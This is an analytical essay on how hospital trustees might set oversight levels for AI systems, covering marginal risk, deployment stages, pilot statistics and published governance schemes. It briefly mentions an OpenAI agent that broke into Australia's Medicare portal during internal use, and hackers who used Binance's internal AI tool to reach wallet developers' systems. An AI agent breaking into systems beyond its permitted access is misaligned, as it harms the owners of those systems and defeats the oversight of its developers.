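Some health organisations already test products before committing to them. For *Health System- and Payer-Level Decision-Making Processes*, Herzog, Park and Quanbeck (2026) interviewed nine leaders from an American health system and the organisations that pay for its care about digital tools for patients, not necessarily using AI. One described trying a product for a limited time and signing a formal contract only if staff liked it. Another would sometimes go ahead without much data if a tool addressed a high-priority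 problem, such as deaths in childbirth, and seemed to pose no risk of harm. That is reasonable when the hospital can easily stop using the tool, but it should still find out afterwards whether the tool worked.

### Who gains and who is harmed

When the total benefit is large, a board can miss harm to some people. Sánchez describes a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. It used past spending on a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm chose too few Black patients. In a simulation, researchers replaced spending with a direct measure of illness, and the share of chosen patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm had predicted spending accurately, so a report on its accuracy would not have alerted the board to this problem.

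Management can partly address this problem by reporting results for each group. The Swedish researchers did so, and according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), AI raised the share of cancers detected in women with extremely dense breasts from 60% to 71.1%. A hospital could also calculate the sepsis model's net benefit separately for older patients or for each ward.

The trustees cannot tell from separate figures alone whether one person's gain justifies another's harm. A patient who accepts a risky implant hopes to benefit from it, but with the note tool, the doctor saves time while the patient bears the risk of a false allergy in the record. The hospital could pass on some of the gain by giving patients longer appointments, or it could book more appointments. No formula can make that choice, and the trustees should make it because they are accountable for the hospital's purpose.

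### The cost of not using AI

A board that looks only for danger can also do harm by refusing or delaying a useful system. One director told Deloitte that audit committees spend a lot of time on what can go wrong but rarely ask what the company misses by not using AI. Deloitte sells AI services, so it has an interest in that message, but the Swedish trial shows that the loss can be real. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year and gets the same results would find about 70 more cancers a year with AI. If its board delayed for a year, most of those 70 women would probably learn of their cancer later, though some of the cancers might never have harmed them.

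Staff shortages can make waiting more harmful. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) notes that many programmes lack radiologists just as new guidelines extend screening to more age groups. For sepsis, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Multiplying that figure by the hours of warning a model gives would be a mistake, because an early alert helps only if staff then treat the patient sooner.

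Delay harms patients only to the extent that the system would have helped them. A hospital that turned down Epic's first sepsis model would have lost very little, and could have bought a much better one four years later. Turning down the second version may be a greater loss, but nobody has yet measured how much greater. Trustees should therefore require the same quality of evidence for a claim that delay harms patients as for a claim that the system is safe.

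Every project also takes staff and money from others. A leader whom Herzog and colleagues interviewed had "2,000 things" to consider at any one time and had to drop many ideas for lack of capacity. The trustees can't review everything that management turns down, but once a year they could ask for the three rejected or delayed projects with the largest expected benefit, and the reason for each decision. If management delayed the sepsis model because the note tool was using all the technical staff, the trustees might want to put the sepsis model first.

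## The view that only the risk AI adds should count

On this view, a hospital's trustees should look only at the difference an AI system makes, and save their time for the systems that make things worse. Even without AI, nurses sometimes miss sepsis, doctors leave things out of notes, and buyers order the wrong gloves, and the trustees keep the hospital open knowing this.

### Why the difference matters

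Suppose the hospital misses 20 of every 100 sepsis cases with the sepsis model in use, and 30 when nurses work without it. A trustee who saw only the first figure might want to switch the model off, holding it to a standard that nobody had applied to the nurses. Switching it off would mean ten more missed cases in every 100.

Comparing the risk with and without the AI also corrects a weakness in grading by purpose, which puts the sepsis model near the top of the list because sepsis kills people, even though it would kill people without the model too. If the model reduces the number of missed cases, and the note tool gets allergies wrong more often than doctors who type their own notes, the trustees might do more good by studying the note tool.

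### How the baseline decides the answer

Added risk is the risk with the AI system minus a baseline, the risk of what people would do without it. The answer can be negative, which means the system makes things safer. In this invented example, the hospital misses 20 of every 100 sepsis cases with the model, and only the baseline changes:

| Baseline | Cases missed per 100 | Misses the model adds |
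|---|---|---|
| Today's nurses, without the model | 30 | −10 |
| A larger nursing staff, without the model | 15 | +5 |
| The hospital's previous model | 22 | −2 |
| A poor model at a neighbouring hospital | 50 | −30 |

AI developers have a similar choice of baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists several options, including human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model.

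The definition rules out the neighbouring hospital as a baseline, because this hospital would not use that model if it turned down its own. The choice between the first two rows depends on the budget. If the money for the model would otherwise pay for more nurses, the right baseline is 15 and the model adds risk. The manager who wants the model will prefer to compare it with today's understaffed wards, so the trustees should ask management to name the realistic alternative before anyone sees the test results.

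This view also requires someone to measure the baseline risk. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers often test AI against people or older software never formally certified as safe. A hospital may not know how many sepsis cases its nurses miss, and it should find out before it launches an AI alert system. If it waited two years, nurses who had come to rely on the alerts might miss more cases without them, which would make the system look better than it is.

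### What an average can hide

Suppose staff handle 10,000 cases a year and make errors in 4% of them, or 400. With AI, the rate is 3%, or 300. If the errors are independent, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A pilot with 200 cases in each group would be much less informative, because the same rates would produce about eight errors without AI and six with it.

Now suppose all 300 remaining errors come from one fault. The system misreads a laboratory result in patients with kidney disease, who account for 1,000 of the cases.

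| Patients | Errors by staff alone | Errors with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with kidney disease | 40 (4%) | 300 (30%) |
| 9,000 others | 360 (4%) | 0 |
| All 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 300 (3%) |

The total number of errors has fallen by a quarter, but patients with kidney disease are now seven and a half times as likely to suffer one. At least 260 of them would have been fine without the AI. Someone who saw only the two averages would see an improvement.

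One advantage of a single fault is that one repair can remove all 300 errors, which isn't possible with 400 unrelated slips by tired staff. But someone has to notice the fault first, and a hospital that doesn't report errors by patient group could miss it for years.

Averages also don't show whether errors happen all at once. A system with a 3% chance each year of getting all 10,000 cases wrong would average 300 errors a year too. Staff whose mistakes are independent would make about 360 to 440 errors in most years, and would essentially never get every case wrong. The trustees should therefore ask for the average number of errors a year and also the largest number that one fault could cause before somebody stopped it.

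### Research on people

The closest legal precedent is the American system for reviewing research on human subjects. An institutional review board, a committee of at least five members, reviews research that the federal government funds or regulates. At least one member must be a non-scientist, and at least one must have no other connection to the institution. The rules, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, set out three routes a study can take.

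| Route | What qualifies | Who reviews it | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Listed types of research, including many surveys and studies of ordinary teaching | Usually no review board, though some types need a limited review | None required |
| Expedited | Listed types with no more than minimal risk; minor changes to approved research | The review board's chair, or experienced members whom the chair picks | Usually none required |
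| Full | Other research | A majority of the review board at a meeting, including a non-scientist | Usually at least once a year |

Risk is minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily face "in daily life" or in routine examinations. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* raises the question of whose daily life this means, since very ill patients may have invasive procedures regularly. HHS's *Understanding Minimal Risk*, a set of cases from a federal advisory committee, includes an hour-long interview about end-of-life decisions with people at a cancer treatment centre. Some of these patients may already be discussing such decisions with their doctors, though many healthy people would find the conversation disturbing.

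If the baseline is the risk that the sickest patients already face, researchers could expose them to serious new risks and still call the added risk minimal. A hospital board would make the same mistake if it gave an AI system light oversight because the ward was already dangerous.

When a review board decides whether to approve a study, it counts "only those risks and benefits that may result from the research". If researchers test the memory of epilepsy patients who are having brain surgery anyway, the board counts the risks of the memory tests but not those of the surgery.

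A hospital would make the same subtraction for an AI system, but this is only part of the procedure. The comparison with daily life largely determines which review route a study takes, and the review board uses the subtraction afterwards, when it weighs risk against benefit. The board must also check that researchers choose subjects fairly, so a low average risk would not justify putting most of the danger on one group. The precedent therefore supports using added risk in approval decisions more than it supports setting the level of oversight by added risk alone.

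Trustees could also borrow some of the procedure. A reviewer on the expedited route can approve a study, but only the full review board can reject one, and the other members must be told about every expedited approval. The institution's officials can block a study that the review board has approved, but they cannot allow one that it has refused. The hospital's quality committee could similarly let its chair clear AI systems on an agreed list, provided the chair tells the other members about each one.

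They should not copy the instruction to ignore the possible long-range effects of applying the research findings. That instruction may be sensible for a review board, which can hardly predict how one study will change public policy. But a hospital will have to deal with the effects itself if its nurses slowly lose the habit of looking for sepsis.

### The marginal-risk debate

AI developers make the same subtraction and call the result marginal risk. The idea became prominent in a dispute about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which the developer cannot take back. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a policy brief that urged people to compare the risk of these models with that of closed models or of older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed the idea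 into six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of how much risk open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

For example, a language model can give accurate information about germs that could cause a pandemic, but in 2024 much of that information was already on the internet. A test that found only that the model could provide this information would not establish that the model added risk. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and judged six of the studies incomplete.

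Their own preliminary analysis found that the added risk varied by threat. They thought open models added little to the risk that attackers would use software to find security flaws, since attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. But the models added considerable risk of sexual images made without people's consent, because users could tune a model to depict a particular person and it was hard to see what would stop them.

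The finding about security flaws may be out of date, since AI has become much better at hacking. But the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal ran on a closed model, so that breach doesn't show how much risk open models add. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing again after any material change in a model's training, tools or method of release, because a comparison at release does not establish how much harm may follow. It also notes that most evaluations still lack systematic baselines, more than two years after Kapoor and colleagues made the same complaint.

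Developers now use marginal risk in their safety frameworks. The Centre for the Governance of AI considers this sensible in general, and marginal risk is usually easier to measure than total risk. But according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some frameworks let a developer weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that people who want to misuse AI could use the competitor's model instead, so the total risk would hardly change.

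The report explains how such clauses could increase total risk. One danger is that a developer, which has to judge a competitor's safeguards from the outside, may underestimate them and lower its own below them. A competitor with the same clause could then lower its safeguards too.

### How small additions build up

A board that reviews each system separately can approve many small risks without noticing how large they are together. Suppose the hospital has sixty AI systems, and each adds a 1% chance a year of seriously injuring a patient. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious injury in a year is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%.

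A moving baseline can hide the increase even when there is only one system. If the hospital accepts any update that makes the sepsis model miss at most 5% more cases than the previous version, ten updates could raise the number of missed cases by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn of this "boiling frog" effect across the AI industry, where developers compare new models with different baselines. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from baselines that include the riskiest models already available. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which kind they use. If a developer includes existing models in the baseline, every release makes the next one look safer.

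*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against counting only the added risk. It gives the example of a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, or about 11% a year. The post argues that this risk would not be acceptable just because other laboratories were careless too.

A correct subtraction leads to the same verdict. An accident at another laboratory would not replace an accident at this one, so this laboratory adds nearly all of its 11%. It would be a mistake to compare the laboratory with its peers instead of with what would happen if it closed.

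An example from the discussion under the post is harder to answer. Suppose three AI developers are each, independently, 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. Any two of them make a catastrophe 96% likely, and the third raises that to only 99.2%. Each developer could truthfully say that it adds about three percentage points, although together they make a catastrophe almost certain. The subtraction is correct, but it is a very poor guide to what anyone should do.

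Defenders of counting only added risk can reply that the board should fix the baseline and keep a running total. The hospital could always compare the sepsis model with nurses' performance before the first version arrived, however many updates followed. It could also forbid any increase in risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe a European transport rule, known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If each new system meets that rule, small increases in risk can't accumulate.

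The hospital is also in a better position than the three developers, because it controls all its systems. The trustees can set a limit on the total risk and refuse any system that would push the total over it. Other industries already have such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight.

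This is a good reply, but it is inconsistent with the claim that only added risk should count, because a limit on the total is a limit on absolute risk. Somebody also has to track how close the hospital is to that limit, which is hard because a missed sepsis case and a wrong order of gloves can't sensibly be added together. The trustees would probably need a separate limit for each kind of harm.

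### Risks with no useful baseline

Some risks barely exist until an organisation starts using AI. Subtracting the baseline risk still works in these cases, because the baseline is close to zero and nearly all the risk is added. But the hospital has no past record from which to estimate that risk, and comparing ordinary error rates will not reveal it.

Speed is one source of such risks. If a clerk who moves 20 appointments an hour misunderstands a new rule, the clerk will move 160 wrongly in an eight-hour shift, while an agent that moves 500 an hour with the same misunderstanding will move 4,000 wrongly. The agent could be more accurate than the clerk over a year and still do much more harm in one day. Limiting how many appointments the agent can move before a person checks a sample would help more here than comparing averages again.

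Dependence on one supplier is another risk that AI can add. If the note tool has replaced the hospital's typists, one failure at the supplier could leave every clinic without notes, whereas the typists would not normally all be off sick on the same morning. The hospital may also no longer be able to go back to using typists. Moynihan and Ganapathy warned fund directors in 2023 that this kind of dependence is easy to miss. Investors could choose among many trading apps, but three wholesale firms executed close to 90% of the trading by value.

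### The Binance theft

AI can also give attackers a new way to break into systems. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) summarises the company's account of the theft.

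In June, an employee on the team that develops Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the incident had exposed who worked on the team. In September, another engineer interviewed for a job at a fake company and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October, the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they started moving the money. They took 233 million units of one currency in four minutes, and the transfers continued for nearly four hours.

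Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* in November that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps relied on familiar weaknesses, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and Segal said none of it "required a model."

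It is hard to say how much risk the AI tool added. The hackers already controlled an engineer's computer. Without the tool, they might have reached the wallet developers some other way, or Binance might have caught them trying. The two news reports don't explain what the tool did, so its contribution could be anything from almost nothing to most of the loss. Comparing the tool's mistakes with those of engineers would not have revealed the danger beforehand, because a tool can help an intruder without making a mistake.

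A board can still usefully ask what difference AI makes. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026), a column about the theft, the South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook wants executives to ask whose instructions their company's AI will carry out, and how far. Lee warns that connecting AI to an administrator's account for convenience can increase the damage from an attack.

The trustees could ask what a hacker who had taken over a buyer's computer could do through the purchasing agent but not through the buyer's own account. If the agent has the same permissions and spending limits as the buyer, it probably adds little risk. If management has given it an administrator's account, the hacker gains access to everything that account can reach, no matter how accurately the agent places orders.

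## The view that oversight should follow the stage of deployment

The hospital's purchasing agent is still in testing, and a human buyer confirms each order, so its mistakes can do little damage. A year later the same agent might place every order by itself. Its purpose and technology would be the same, but the trustees would have more reason to worry. Some people therefore want a board's oversight to depend on the stage of deployment, although they disagree about whether later or earlier stages need more.

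### More oversight later, or more at the start

The argument for more oversight at later stages is that harm grows with the number of patients exposed. If a fault injures one patient in a thousand, a pilot with 300 patients will probably injure nobody, while full use with 100,000 patients will injure about 100. If Sandlin and colleagues are right about how few pilots succeed, directors who studied every pilot would also spend most of that time on systems that never reached full use.

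The argument for more oversight early is that a system is easiest to change or stop before anyone depends on it. The hospital can turn down the note tool in one meeting while it is still a proposal. Once every clinic uses the tool and the typists have left, the hospital would have to hire typists again and persuade doctors to give up something they like in order to switch it off.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects of a technology become evident only as people build it into products, use it widely and organise their work around it, and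 these same changes make it hard to remove.

The dilemma only partly supports early oversight, because directors who intervene early know the least. Collingridge also proposed ways to stay able to change course, such as keeping several options open, choosing technology that tolerates errors, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected some of his proposals. The hospital could sign a one-year contract for the note tool, introduce it one clinic at a time and keep a few typists. The trustees could insist on all of this at the proposal stage, before they know whether the tool works.

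### The evidence at each stage

Schemes for health-care AI divide a system's life into slightly different stages. CHAI's *Responsible AI Guide* (2025), for example, puts a pilot after a separate assessment stage. The questions in this table are suggestions for a board.

| Stage | Best evidence available | What the board could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Other organisations' results and the supplier's claims | What is the worst that could happen, and how would we get out? |
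| Test on past data | How often the system would have been right about earlier cases | Did the test use our own records, and who ran it? |
| Silent running | How accurate the system is on today's cases, while staff can't see its output | How far did accuracy fall from the test on past data? |
| Limited pilot | How staff use the system, and any common harms | What result would make us stop? |
| Full use | Rarer harms, results for small groups, and whether the benefit lasts | What has got worse since launch? |
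| Change | The old and new versions compared on the same cases | Which of our earlier results still apply? |
| Retirement | Whether staff can do the work without the system | Who still depends on it, and what will replace it? |

At the proposal stage, management can at least write down what it expects. In *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings*, Owoyemi, Osuchukwu and colleagues (2025) developed 35 questions with a panel of health-care professionals. The planning questions cover the expected effects on patients and staff, and whether anyone has done an economic analysis. The first draft had 45 questions, and one panellist warned that people tend to gloss over a list that long, so a board would do better with two or three.

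A test on past data is inexpensive and puts no patient at risk, but a model can pass it for the wrong reason. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes a public set of medical images in which 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. A model trained on those images could learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and would then miss patients who hadn't been treated yet. Many hospitals don't do even this much testing. The paper also reports that most American hospitals use predictive models, but only two-thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias.

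In silent running, also called shadow mode, the system processes current patients' data but staff do not see the results. *The silent trial* describes a model that looked for blockages in infants with swollen kidneys. Its AUC was 0.90 in earlier testing on past data but 0.50, no better than guessing, in silent running. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two sets of silent-trial data. If a hospital had skipped silent running and gone straight to a pilot, its doctors would have been given the uncorrected predictions.

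Silent running needs less ethical review than a pilot because it does not affect care. It typically qualifies for expedited review by an institutional review board, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, although the reviewers must still decide whether the software is a medical device and check it for bias. British hospitals used the same approach for software that reads chest X-rays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* explains that hospital managers could approve the work as an evaluation of an existing service because the radiologists could not see the output.

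Silent running is also the last good chance to measure a warning model's accuracy directly. Once nurses act on sepsis alerts, a patient they treat early may never develop sepsis, which makes a correct alert look like a false alarm. But silent running doesn't test whether nurses will respond to the alerts. The quality of these trials varies widely, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found no clear guidelines for them. A trustee who hears that a system "passed a silent trial" should ask how many patients the trial covered and what result would have counted as failing.

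Much less is known about the end of a system's life. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models. Retirement is easy to put off because an old system that still runs rarely causes a crisis. Many organisations kept Epic's first sepsis model for years after the company released a better one. The trustees could ask management once a year which of its AI systems it would not buy today. Switching a system off also needs a plan, because nurses who have relied on alerts may need practice at spotting sepsis without them.

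### What a pilot without injuries proves

If 300 patients take part in the sepsis pilot and the model seriously harms none of them, that result is not enough for management to tell the trustees that the model is safe. If the true rate of serious harm is p, and each patient's risk is independent, the chance of seeing no serious harm in 300 patients is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 1%, so the result is compatible with a model that seriously harms about one patient in a hundred.

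Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. If none of n people suffers a harm, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Patients in the pilot, none harmed | Highest rate of harm still plausible | Harmed if 100,000 people are exposed at that rate |
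|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero, so the trustees should not expect 1,000 injuries after a clean pilot of 300. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that in drug safety the rule can make a harm that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. A more cautious board can ask for a higher level of confidence, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula that works for any level. At 99%, the limit for 300 patients rises to about 1.5%.

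The limit is much higher for small groups. If 30 of the 300 patients have kidney disease, the pilot can't rule out a harm rate of about 10% among them.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed the harm. A false allergy in a visit note might cause no harm until the patient needs that drug two years later, so a three-month pilot of the note tool would almost certainly miss it. For sepsis, a count of zero is hard to establish because some of the patients will die whatever the hospital does, and the hospital would need a comparison with similar wards to tell whether the model contributed.

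This arithmetic weakens the case for putting nearly all oversight at the start. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the hospital would need 30,000 patients without an injury, far more than two wards could supply. Only full use can reveal harms that rare, so somebody has to keep looking for them during that stage.

The same arithmetic supports expanding in steps. If the hospital goes from 300 patients straight to 100,000, it could harm up to about 1,000 people at the highest plausible rate. If it goes to 3,000 first, it could harm up to about 30 before it stops to check. As long as each step is ten times as large as the last and nobody has been harmed so far, the upper limit for the next step is always about 30 people. The trustees could agree to the steps in advance and leave management to carry them out, with a report to the quality committee before each expansion.

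### Three schemes for health-care AI

Duke Health, which runs hospitals in North Carolina, has a committee that reviews algorithms at checkpoints. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases. Developers first test a model on past data, then run it silently. Next, a small group of users tries it so Duke can compare it with existing practice. Finally, Duke deploys it widely and checks regularly whether its performance has drifted. The committee was already managing 52 models when *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) described the system. Duke Health now also applies its checkpoints to products it buys.

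A draft list in Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) shows what a reviewer might want before clinical use. It includes results from new patients, a check of a small sample of medical records, a plan for monitoring, and criteria for updating or retiring the tool. Writing the retirement criteria before launch is especially useful because nobody has a reason to defend the system yet. Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs the programme, says in Duke University's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care* that a tool does not go forward if it is unclear whether it helps.

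Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of ways to make health-care algorithms fairer, all from before December 2022. Most reported success, but none had tested its method in a real clinical setting, so all the evidence came from the first of Duke's four phases. If a supplier promises that it has removed bias from a model, the trustees should ask whether anyone has checked this since the model was first used on patients.

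*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that a large American health system built for itself. A data scientist starts with ten screening questions, such as whether the AI could cause more than minor harm. A system that raises no concern is low-risk and can go ahead, and about half of those reviewed have passed this way. The others get an in-depth review. If that review finds a high risk, a governance committee decides whether to launch the system under strict conditions, limit it to a pilot or research study, or reject it.

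Under FAIR-AI, weak evidence alone can make a system high-risk. Wells and colleagues found that many products lacked the evidence to justify a launch, and a pilot is a way to get it. After launch, the leader responsible for the system must regularly confirm that staff still use it as approved, that the data and the work around it have not changed much, that it delivers the expected benefit, and that no new risks or legal concerns have appeared. That leader probably wants to keep the system, so the board should have somebody else check a sample of these confirmations.

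In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (2025), Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu sort medical AI by how far it departs from accepted practice and how uncertain its effects are.

| Category | Example | Ethics committee approval | Human oversight | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard use | Drafting discharge summaries | Not needed | Minimal | Monitoring after launch |
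| Innovative use | Judging how urgent emergency patients are | Required | Regular | A comparison with current practice, such as a randomised trial |
| Experimental use | Choosing embryos for IVF | Required | Continuous | Early studies of safety and usefulness in live care |

Their main example is Consent-GPT, a hypothetical chatbot that explains an operation to patients and seeks their consent. They class it as innovative. At first, somebody would evaluate every conversation and the surgeon would review the patient's consent. Later, staff might review only the conversations that the chatbot, a clinician or the patient flagged as difficult. Oversight would become lighter as evidence arrived, even though more patients would be using the chatbot. Under the exposure argument, oversight should instead become heavier as the number of patients grows.

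That reduction is reasonable for checks on individual conversations, since a surgeon can't repeat every one forever. But reducing the trustees' own attention in the same way would be a mistake, because when staff check fewer conversations, a fault can affect more patients before anyone sees it.

Taken literally, the scheme's formula would reward a supplier for having poor evidence of benefit. Allen and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a harm, its severity and the uncertainty of the estimates, where uncertainty is one divided by confidence. Halving the confidence therefore doubles the calculated risk, which is suitably cautious. But they calculate expected benefit in the same way, so halving the confidence in a benefit doubles the calculated benefit. The flaw matters less because they set no numerical cut-offs and would leave the final weighing to discussion, but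 a board should not copy the formula.

The hospital's note tool would probably get different oversight under the two published schemes. Under Allen and colleagues' scheme, it might count as standard use, because drafting a visit note is much like drafting a discharge summary, and the hospital could then launch it with light monitoring. Under FAIR-AI, recording people counts as handling sensitive data, so the tool would be high-risk and go to the governance committee.

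### Pilots that skip review or never end

The US government's memorandum on AI in federal agencies, M-25-21, lets an agency pilot a high-impact system without following all seven minimum practices if the pilot is limited in size and length and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. The agency must still follow the practices where it can and let people choose whether to take part where possible. This fits the view that oversight should grow with exposure, because a small pilot can hurt only a few people.

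The pilot may be the most dangerous stage for those few people, though, because staff are still learning to use the system and nobody knows how often it fails. Allen and colleagues would require an ethics committee to approve an innovative system before any patient used it, however small the pilot. Their rule is better for patients who can't easily refuse, such as those on the hospital's two sepsis wards. The exemption makes more sense for office software whose users are volunteers and whose mistakes are easy to reverse.

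An exemption for pilots also gives management a reason never to finish one. The sepsis pilot might spread from two wards to four at a nurse manager's request, and then to eight, without any single decision seeming important enough to take to the trustees. After two years, most of the hospital would be using a system that nobody had approved for full use.

The hospital can prevent this by giving each pilot an end date and a maximum number of patients. When the pilot reaches either limit, the system is turned off unless the quality committee votes to continue. Management would then have to produce results to keep the system, whereas an open-ended pilot continues unless somebody objects. The committee should be able to grant one short extension, since abruptly removing a useful alert could harm patients. UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee (AOC)* approved 14 of the first 20 models,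 some on the condition that a pilot succeeded. Such a condition is useful only if somebody has the power to end the project when the pilot fails. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, an online guide for academic medicine, recommends a governing body with that authority and its own budget.

### Updates that restart the clock

A large update can make earlier evidence out of date. If the hospital has used the sepsis model on 3,000 patients without harm and the supplier then replaces it, the hospital has no evidence from patients on the new version. If the hospital monitored 300 patients a month and the supplier made a major update every month, it would monitor each version on only 300 patients. By the rule of three, the hospital could then never rule out a harm rate of 1% from live use alone.

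Repeating every stage for every update would be impractical and would delay repairs. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan. A company applying to sell a medical device can describe the changes it expects to make later, how it will test each one, and what risks the changes could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may still need one.

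M-25-21's exemption postpones some of the work until a system has proved promising, whereas under a change plan the maker and the FDA agree on the tests before the first sale. The plan also deals better with Collingridge's dilemma, because the maker and the FDA only have to agree on how they would find out that a version had gone wrong and what they would do about it, without predicting which version that will be.

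*AEGIS*, a paper from October 2026, shows how software could apply such rules to a model that keeps changing. Each new version must stay above a fixed minimum, and the software compares it with a fixed performance reference so that the baseline does not move with each update. In a test with sepsis models, one version got only conditional approval because of drift between sites, and the next went to clinical review because it had fallen below the reference.

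The hospital could put a simpler version in its contracts. The supplier of the note tool would have to announce updates in advance, and the hospital would test each new version on the same 200 recorded consultations, with the patients' permission, before doctors used it. The test would be required for changes like replacing the language model, but not for ones like fixing a button. If the new version did worse, the tool would go back to a pilot. Allen and colleagues similarly want hospitals to reconsider a system's category when updates or new evidence change its risks, so a system in standard use could become experimental again. But the supplier may not hear about changes to the language model, and the trustees can't make it announce changes it doesn't know about.

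### Models that developers use before release

AI developers use new models in their own work for weeks or months before releasing them, but these stages are defined as if a system's first contact with the outside world came at release. An oversight rule based on the number of customers would place a model in internal use near the lowest level of oversight, because it has no customers yet.

The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had no customers but could access the internet. A developer's board would learn more from asking what a model can access than how many people use it. The board could count it as a deployment when staff first give a new model real tools, and require separate approval and evidence for that step.

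Rules often start to apply too late to guide a board's oversight of the early stages. The EU's AI Act largely excludes research, testing and development done before a developer sells a system or puts it into service. But testing is hard to distinguish from service when engineers test a model by having it do their work. California's SB 53 is a better guide here because it also covers internal use.

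The number of runs also makes internal use riskier than it sounds. OpenAI's review after the Medicare breach covered billions of agent runs. Suppose a developer had tested an agent three million times without a serious incident, a far larger test than any hospital could manage. By the rule of three, the agent could still cause one incident in every million runs. A billion internal runs could then cause 1,000 incidents before the company sold the agent to anyone.

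## The view that several factors should be combined into one rating

The hospital's purchasing agent seems harmless if the trustees consider only its purpose or its stage of deployment, but much riskier if they consider what it will be able to do without a person. The sepsis model is a fairly simple technology, but it is used where mistakes can kill. Supporters of combined ratings think a board should not have to choose a single factor by which to judge a system. Management would score each system on several factors and combine the scores by a fixed rule to set the oversight level.

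### The case for one rating

The best argument for combining factors is that each one leaves out something another covers. A board can't reliably judge how likely a system is to fail from its purpose, or how badly a failure would hurt somebody from its technology. A system that adds no risk on average can still endanger one group of patients. If a board looked only at the stage of deployment, it would treat a pilot of scheduling software the same as a pilot on very ill people. A board that relied on one factor would keep making the same kind of mistake, and a manager who wanted less scrutiny would soon learn which fact to play down.

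A combined rating also settles in advance which systems the board will see. The trustees would approve the factors and the rule once, probably in a meeting or two, and management would apply them to all sixty systems. If a trustee later asked why the note tool had never reached the quality committee, management could show the tool's scores, and the trustee could dispute one of them.

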